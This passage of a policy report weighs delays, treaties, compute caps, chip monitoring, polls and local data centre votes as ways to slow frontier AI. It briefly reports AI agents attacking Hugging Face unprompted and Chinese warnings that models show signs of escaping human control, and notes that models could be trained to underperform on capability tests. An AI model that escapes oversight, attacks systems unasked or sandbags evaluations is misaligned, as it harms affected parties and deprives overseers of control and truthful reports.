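| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Delaying frontier AI leads to more deaths than it prevents if safety barely improves in the meantime. If safety improves very fast, a short delay removes most of the risk. The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls moderately fast.

By the same calculation, a waiting period of 126 days would be worthwhile if it reduced a starting risk of 20% by only about 0.7 percentage points. The reduction needed is probably even smaller, because the calculation overstates the harm of short delays about threefold. It assumes a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, which means 2.5% of them die each year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population actually does.

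Bostrom also finds that high risks are often still worth taking for people who value the near future more than the distant one, and for people to whom each additional year of life matters less than the last. In many cases he favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety from a system they can study. Amodei similarly says that slowing down makes sense now but made little sense in 2023. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

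Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on excluding people not yet born. If future generations count too, extinction would mean losing far more than 40 years of life per living person, while a delay of a few years would barely affect those generations. Even someone who accepts the exclusion may doubt that superintelligence would quickly bring 1,400-year lives. If it brought only 40 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 50%.

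### The case for a longer slowdown

Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, called "Pacing the Frontier" progress but said it played down the danger. The signers wanted more time for security and oversight, but he argued that neither would restrain a system that could keep improving itself. Mowshowitz thought a blunter letter would have lost too many signatures, but he calls Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate" even if other companies copy them.

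Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal and that good choices can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, even with AI doing some of the research. Neither can prove his view, because nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

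A longer wait would delay superintelligence further. If the delay grew in proportion to the 60-day result, a wait of almost six months would delay it by a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A wait that long would be difficult to introduce all at once, which is a practical argument for starting with 14 or 90 days. Companies and auditors would learn how to run the system, and Amodei's proposed agency could then lengthen the wait without a new law.

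The American lead over China limits how much the United States can slow down by itself. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

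## Proposals to ban superintelligence by treaty

Researchers have recently drafted treaties to prevent superintelligence, borrowing heavily from nuclear agreements that governments reached after an earlier proposal failed. In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. The talks broke down, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

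### The Baruch Plan

The American offer grew out of a report published in March 1946 under the names of Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it. The report argued that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and every country would suspect the others of diverting some. It therefore proposed that an international authority own all the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as making medical isotopes, under licence. Any other uranium mining would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what the uranium was for.

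Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. Under his proposal, the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

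Each side proposed that the other take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its secret bomb programme while the United States was still armed. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy the only atomic bombs in the world without a reliable way to check that nobody was building more. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

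### What inspection achieved later

Governments eventually settled for inspecting nationally owned nuclear plants, an approach the 1946 report had considered inadequate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament.

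*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with military alliances and the cost of a bomb.

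The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop every country from pursuing nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The treaty also set no limit on the American and Soviet arsenals, which together kept growing until the mid-1980s.

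Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a treaty on superintelligence would have to work much better than nuclear non-proliferation has. The world has survived four extra nuclear powers, but they believe one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. 苏 and 贾 (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, doubt that the nuclear comparison is a good guide at all. They argue that it hides real differences between the technologies, and that a Cold War view of AI leaves out every country except the United States and China.

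### Aguirre's limits and the Statement on Superintelligence

In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre (2024) of the Future of Life Institute proposes permanent hard limits on the computation used to train a neural network and on how fast the network may run. The second limit matters because a fast system can do a great deal before anyone notices. Aguirre estimates that processing text at human speed takes at most about 10^16 operations per second. A system running a hundred times faster could do a year's worth of reading and writing in under four days.

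Aguirre would still allow narrow systems that are superhuman at one task, and argues that these and today's general models can provide nearly all the benefits people want. He points out that societies have declined to pursue human cloning and advanced biological weapons. He also suggested that 10^25 FLOP of training compute might mark the boundary between human-level and superhuman AI. However, more than 30 models had passed that level by June 2025, and none was better than the best humans at nearly everything, so the threshold evidently does not mark the boundary precisely.

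The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks. The statement treats public consent as separate from the factual question of safety. European governments had neglected consent when they first admitted GM crops. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or whether agreement among 80% of AI researchers, for example, would count as consensus.

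The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns against setting the standard for lifting a ban too high. During a ban, people keep dying of disease and civilisation remains exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Using rough figures for both, he estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks the first few years would easily achieve that. But a ban that lasted until safety was nearly certain might continue long after safety research had stopped making much difference.

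Some lawmakers have proposed national bans. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes bills in the United States and Britain. Such laws could stop companies in those countries, but not laboratories elsewhere. Also in September, world leaders at the United Nations called for AI development to be paced and coordinated. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call but said that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

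### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues drafted a complete treaty to show what such a solution might look like. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had also borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2025 version defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the treaty would regulate the training that might produce one.

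| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones at anything near the present scale. The treaty would treat unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The 1946 report treated unauthorised uranium mining in much the same way.

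To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and moves it into a declared facility. The owners may keep using their chips remotely.
2. It registers the location, type and number of the chips, and updates the register at least every 90 days.
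3. It gives 14 days' notice before moving any of them, and waits for the treaty's technical body to approve the transfer.
4. It keeps broken chips on the register until that body certifies their destruction.
5. Monitors at the factories track new chips until they reach a declared facility.

Inspectors would watch the declared facilities continuously. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. Countries could also request up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, which would have to open the site within 24 hours.

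Each surprise inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, the initial members of the treaty's executive council. If American intelligence suspected a secret data centre in China, the Chinese government could block the inspection. Baruch had tried to abolish this kind of veto. Neither government would be likely to sign without the veto, and a refusal would at least warn the other side. But the veto would make inspections weakest in the two countries that matter most.

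The treaty would also ban some research, including work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Teaching or publishing banned work would be illegal too. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier models. They dislike restricting research but think a cap on computation would soon fail without it.

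A country could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, and other countries could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal. A small country might comply under pressure, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China surrendering its chips once it no longer trusted the treaty.

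### A cap on intelligence

Several speakers at The Curve, an October 2026 conference, suggested limiting how intelligent AI may become, but offered few details. Newton, who could not name them under the conference's rules, listed some forms such a cap might take. Governments could stop companies from using frontier models for AI research, limit how many copies of itself a system may run, or ban the deployment of models above a certain capability level. He noted that the US government actively opposed the idea.

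Capping intelligence directly, rather than computation, would require choosing what to measure. Suppose a model beats the best humans at 60 tasks out of 100. If the cap is 70, the model is legal, even if those 60 tasks include hacking and biology. A different list of tasks could put the same model over the cap. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the listed tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

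Another difficulty with capping capability is that a developer might learn only after training that a model exceeds the cap. The developer would then have to delete the model and hope that nobody had copied the weights. For this reason, Scher and colleagues propose limiting computation instead, though they would prefer to limit capability directly.

### What inspectors could see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find centres with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building.

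Monitoring chip factories would be easier. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. But China is building its own supply chain, so monitoring may become harder.

Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing. Training requires much more data traffic between chips than answering questions does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still letting them answer questions. Monitoring devices built into chips could eventually replace inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop.

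Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that running existing models would not speed up AI research much, so their draft treaty concentrates on training. That judgment is out of date, because by November 2026 METR had found a large speed-up at Anthropic. They had warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control how they were used. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking existing models to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

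Limits on algorithmic research are the hardest to verify. A researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, although testing it usually takes a lot of computing power. Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce a research ban fairly well on its own territory, but he doubts that the United States or China could become confident that the other had no secret, state-backed project.

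### Falling compute needs

The draft assumes that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take:

10^26 ÷ 3^4.2 ≈ 10^24 FLOP after just over four years.

A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could do that much training in about two years. A treaty that limited only computation would therefore become much weaker within a decade. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the cap and searching for smaller clusters, and eventually monitor home computers.

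Carlsmith makes a similar calculation using the 2024 estimate that compute needs halve every eight months. If the leading developer paused, a rogue group with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower under a ban, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by one estimate cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself.

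Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that a ban lasting decades might fail. Scher and colleagues think safety research may need decades. If both are right, the treaty could give researchers useful time but fail before they finished the work.

### Whether rivals would keep the agreement

Rivals may race even when both would rather slow down, but Carlsmith argues that the danger of extinction can change this. Suppose a country thinks that racing ahead alone carries a 50% risk of extinction, while the risk is only 10% if both sides go slowly. Suppose it also values a world it leads at 100, a world it shares with its rival at 70, and extinction at zero:

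Racing alone: 0.5 × 100 = 50.

Both going slowly: 0.9 × 70 = 63.

This country would rather go slowly if it expects its rival to do the same. Inspections could give it that confidence. But a government that thought racing carried only a 5% risk would value racing alone at 95 and would have good reason to cheat. Agreement about the danger may therefore matter more than the details of the inspections.

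If a country cheated, members would start with sanctions and visa bans under the draft treaty. They could then use cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on it in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas America and China do, and an attack on one of their data centres could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres where others could easily destroy them. This would make the threat clearer, but it would still be dangerous.

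### The risk of concentrating power

Carlsmith worries mainly that stopping dangerous AI could put too much power in a few hands. Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Rival countries have no neutral authority to do this. To judge whether a new model is safe, assessors may need to see how its developer built it, and the US government would assume that Chinese assessors would pass on what they learned.

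Countries could get around this problem by sharing their secrets in one joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either would give a small group control of the most powerful AI. A serious search for secret research would also require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary", and a pause could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones.

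Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power even more. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the system. Carlsmith accepts that uncontrolled development has this danger too, and that a pause could give societies time to build better checks. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing more of their work, and giving their powers an expiry date.

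The draft has some of these protections. It leaves chips in private hands and requires a public statement when a country uses force. But it has no end date, and the United States and China could amend it by themselves, while the other members, which would also be giving up frontier AI, could only make recommendations. A wider council would be fairer, though each new member with a veto would make it harder to act quickly.

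### China's position

Chinese officials and state publications take the danger seriously, but that does not mean China supports a ban. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. It argues that no country can manage such risks alone.

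*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网, calls for safety "red lines" and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It does not define the red lines or propose a cap on capability or computation. It recommends that countries be free to choose their own form of regulation and that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. It favours working through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded in Shanghai in 2026.

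This differs greatly from the draft agreement, which would impose one set of limits on everyone, give two countries control, and deny chips to countries that did not join. 青原 criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and complains that most developing countries have little say in AI rules. China might find the draft more attractive than these objections suggest, since it would have a veto and American companies would have to stop too. But it would also have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, and the Soviet Union refused similar inspections in 1946.

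Chinese suspicion of American motives is another obstacle. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Thorbecke adds that a Chinese government safety framework nevertheless warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers described. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that Anthropic's warning deserves attention but should not become an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with China.

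The new hotline for reporting AI incidents is a much smaller step than a treaty. Scher and colleagues include hotlines among the measures governments could take immediately, well before they agree on any cap. In an encouraging precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test less than two months later. However, they had been negotiating about tests for years, whereas the United States and China have barely begun to discuss limits on AI.

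### Whether superintelligence is too speculative to ban

Some critics think governments should not make laws about a technology that may never exist. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) argued that progress might stall as data and computing power became scarce, and that more training might not fix language models' basic flaws. It also described AI as a tool whose most impressive results still depended on people. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cited evidence that progress had recently slowed.

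O'Shaughnessy's technical argument is weaker now than when it was written. Since then, AI models have gone from completing tasks that take a person minutes to completing tasks that take many hours, and OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. This does not prove that superintelligence is possible, but legislators can no longer assume that the technology is about to stall.

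O'Shaughnessy's other objections still apply. Politicians have limited time, and a debate about extinction can leave them less of it for problems such as privacy, discrimination and lost jobs. Strict licensing can hurt small companies and open-source developers. Governments that treat AI as a national security issue may also exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries from decisions. A treaty run by the United States and China would make that exclusion worse.

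Uncertainty about the future does not by itself rule out a ban. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has held, although Parliament set it before anyone could grow an embryo that long in the lab. The limit therefore hardly restricted researchers at first, whereas a cap of 10^24 FLOP would immediately stop the main work of an industry worth trillions of dollars. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who finds that figure too uncertain to justify a ban could still support a chip register and research on verification, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". These steps would be far less disruptive than stopping now, and without them governments could not enforce a ban even if they later agreed they needed one.

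## What the public chooses in polls, citizens' panels and data centre votes

The Statement on Superintelligence made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting a ban but did not specify how to measure it. A government could use opinion polls, a citizens' panel or a vote. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times, and in November 2026 voters in 41 places voted on the data centres that AI runs on.

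### What the polls found

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and 64% gave that answer, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points either way, so the overall majority holds even at the low end of that range.

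Other pollsters put the question differently. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February 2026 survey in which people could answer "not sure". Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* covers a poll that asked registered voters about how fast people were starting to use AI, rather than how fast the technology was improving.

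| Poll | What people judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Development of AI | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Pew | Advance of AI | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News | Use of AI | 60% | About 30% | 6% | – |

Pew's "not sure" option seems to have drawn people away from "about right" and "too slow", while the share who said "too fast" hardly differed between the polls. The polls were months apart, so this is only suggestive. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people say they are not sure on some AI questions. Leaving that option out makes the public look more decided than it is.

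In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) of the website Our World in Data compared five surveys of general attitudes. He used only surveys that had recruited people at random, with samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. Polls that anyone can sign up for can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a random panel.

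In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said good and 55% said harm. The wording therefore changed the positive share almost fourfold, but critics outnumbered enthusiasts in all five surveys. In Pew's, the ratio was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

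Answers about extinction depend much more on wording. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that some technology "will cause" the end of the human race. In the early summer, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 27% said yes (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

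These answers are compatible, since a person can be concerned about a house fire without expecting one. But campaigners for a ban will quote the 73% who are concerned, and opponents will quote the 73% who didn't call extinction likely. Only 6% of The Argument's voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so many of those who expect extinction either don't quite mean it or see nothing a politician could do about it.

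### Bans, pauses and regulation

People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting a particular law. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, published a poll in which 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept good evidence of safety, and few people would say in a poll that they want unsafe AI.

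Support for regulation in general is just as broad. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

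The same public has little faith in the people who would write the rules. Fox News found that 63% doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A legislator can fairly read these polls as permission to act, but can learn almost nothing from them about whether to choose a waiting period, a compute cap or compulsory audits. None of the questions mentioned the downsides of a limit.

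Americans are also unusually negative about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), though worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Ipsos found a similar divide across 32 countries in 2026, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's effect on society was negative, 10% thought it was positive, and most called it mixed.

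### How a citizens' panel works

A poll records what people think when they are asked. A citizens' panel, or citizens' assembly, tries to find out what they would think after studying the subject. The organisers invite people at random and choose among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members read a briefing, ideally one that both sides have checked, question experts who disagree, and talk in small groups with a facilitator who stops any one person from dominating. In a deliberative poll, a version that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, members also answer the same questionnaire before and after, which shows whether the discussion changed their minds.

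Random selection alone can't make a small group representative. If half the population supports a rule, support in a random group of 100 will fall between roughly 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20. A minority that makes up 5% of the population has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of being absent from a random panel of 12, and less than a 1% chance with a panel of 100. Organisers therefore balance the group deliberately, but they can't fully correct for who accepts the invitation. Most people ignore it, and those who accept probably care more about politics.

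Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in October 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, majorities accepted chatbots that behave like a human or draw on earlier conversations, as long as the user knows. In 2025 Stanford and several AI companies held another forum, on AI agents, with people from the United States and India. Participants were more comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks than with agents in medicine or finance. The questions in both forums were sensible for companies designing products, but nobody asked the participants whether the companies should build more capable models at all.

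Governments have used panels too. Belgium brought 60 randomly chosen residents together over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI in Europe, but negotiators had already agreed the EU's AI Act the previous December. Taiwan's panel was better timed. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people then met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. They favoured making platforms verify who was behind an advertisement, and in July the legislature passed a law requiring this. The panel had a narrow question and a ministry waiting for its answer. Cambridge's review board was in a similar position in 1976, when the council gave it a single question about public health.

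### Letting a panel set the risk tolerance

Researchers including Choi and Rogers (2025) and Schuett and colleagues (2025) have proposed that panels set the risk tolerance for AI. This would fit the standard procedure that Ziosi and colleagues describe, with the panel choosing the criteria and testers estimating the risk.

Suppose a panel borrowed the American reactor goal and decided that AI may add no more than 1 in 2 million to each person's yearly risk of death. A reactor exposes only its neighbours, but AI could expose everyone. For a country of 340 million people, the limit allows:

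340,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 170 expected deaths a year.

A limit of 1 in 2 million on each person's yearly risk of death would allow either 170 separate deaths every year or a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million that the whole population dies at once. A panel could spend a weekend discussing whether the two are equally bad and give a reasoned answer, but a pollster would struggle even to explain the question over the telephone.

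The panel's answer would still depend on its briefing. Members who heard mainly about cures would probably accept more risk than members who heard mainly about runaway agents, so whoever chooses the experts has a good deal of power. An AI company that pays for a panel should not also write its briefing. A number from a panel would be useful only if someone could test a model against it, and nobody can yet do that well for frontier models. For now, a panel could more usefully choose between rules with effects that are easier to describe, such as a 14-day or a 90-day wait.

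### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose to limit data centres in 40 of the 41 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Residents started most of these votes. In *Data Centers on the Ballot*, Montminy (2026) cites a September count in which 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot through petitions and local governments had proposed the other seven. Of the 50 measures Montminy found for all of 2026, 24 were bans or moratoriums, nine concerned a specific project, and seven changed the rules for approval. The other 10 were advisory, so officials could ignore the results.

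Ohio held 21 of the November votes. Four of its towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). One Wisconsin town decided to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

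*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures rejected data centre development. These towns are not typical, because a petition succeeds where people are already angry. The British organisers of GM Nation? had the same difficulty, because the people who attended had chosen to come. But an NBC News exit poll with a wider sample supports the data centre result, with 76% of voters saying they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

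That number had been far lower a few months before. In a poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, 38% would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose one, according to Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026). Nearly half of respondents supported a temporary ban on construction, and only 16% opposed it. So some people who would accept a data centre nearby also wanted a pause in construction. Opinion may have hardened during the campaign, but the polls also differ in whom they asked and in whether people could stay neutral.

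### Bills, water or AI itself

People who oppose data centres give mostly local reasons. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that half the opponents in a Gallup survey mentioned resources such as water and power. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

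Andy Masley, a researcher who reviewed the polling, accepts these as the real reasons. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* summarises his argument and gives examples. In the part of the eastern United States served by the PJM grid, utilities have often charged all their customers for new power lines, even when data centres made the lines necessary. Residents near one Michigan site compared its constant noise to a vacuum cleaner in the living room.

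*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It points out that data centres now poll worse than coal plants, which kill people who live nearby, and that arguments about costs and benefits change few minds. On this reading, people cite water and bills because these are respectable reasons, but their dislike has other sources. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a Pew finding that living near a data centre has little effect on people's views of them, which gives this reading some support.

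One way to test the two views is to see how money changes people's answers. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a local data centre, but only 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their bill, and 12% if it would add $50. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who were opposed or had no opinion what payment would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, though some refused any sum. Someone who voted against a data centre to prevent human extinction would presumably not change sides for that amount. Paying it to each of Piqua's 20,000 residents would cost $200 million, a fifth of what Meta plans to spend there.

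Local costs therefore explain much of the opposition, though not the people who refuse at any price. In the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere offers a broader explanation, that people ask what it will feel like to live next to a data centre, as they do with other large developments. Distrust of AI probably makes them less willing to put up with one. But a vote on a building can't separate these motives, and it doesn't distinguish a centre that trains frontier models from one that stores photographs.

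### What the votes do to AI development

Even a strict local limit does little to restrain capability. Take Ohio's figure of 25 megawatts, and suppose that half the power goes to H100 chips, at 700 watts each, and the rest to cooling and other equipment. At the training speed in the European Commission's example:

12,500,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 18,000 chips

10^26 ÷ (18,000 × 4.9 × 10^14) ≈ 11 million seconds, or about 131 days.

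A data centre small enough to be legal in Defiance could thus train a model that reaches California's threshold for a frontier model in a little over four months, or sooner with newer chips. The limit does block the much larger sites that companies now prefer. Meta, for example, plans a site of up to 1,400 megawatts in Piqua.

A company can also take a blocked project to another town. It is too early to know how many will, but developers have shown they are willing to build in new places. While 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, two-thirds of the planned ones are in rural areas. Moving takes time because a new site needs land, permits and a grid connection. It doesn't reduce the demand for computing, and the new town may have weaker rules or fewer people able to organise a petition.

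Restrictions by whole states would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race in Texas, campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If several of these states acted together, they could slow AI by slowing the growth of computing power across the industry, although hardly anyone had voted on whether to slow AI.

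### The midterms and federal law

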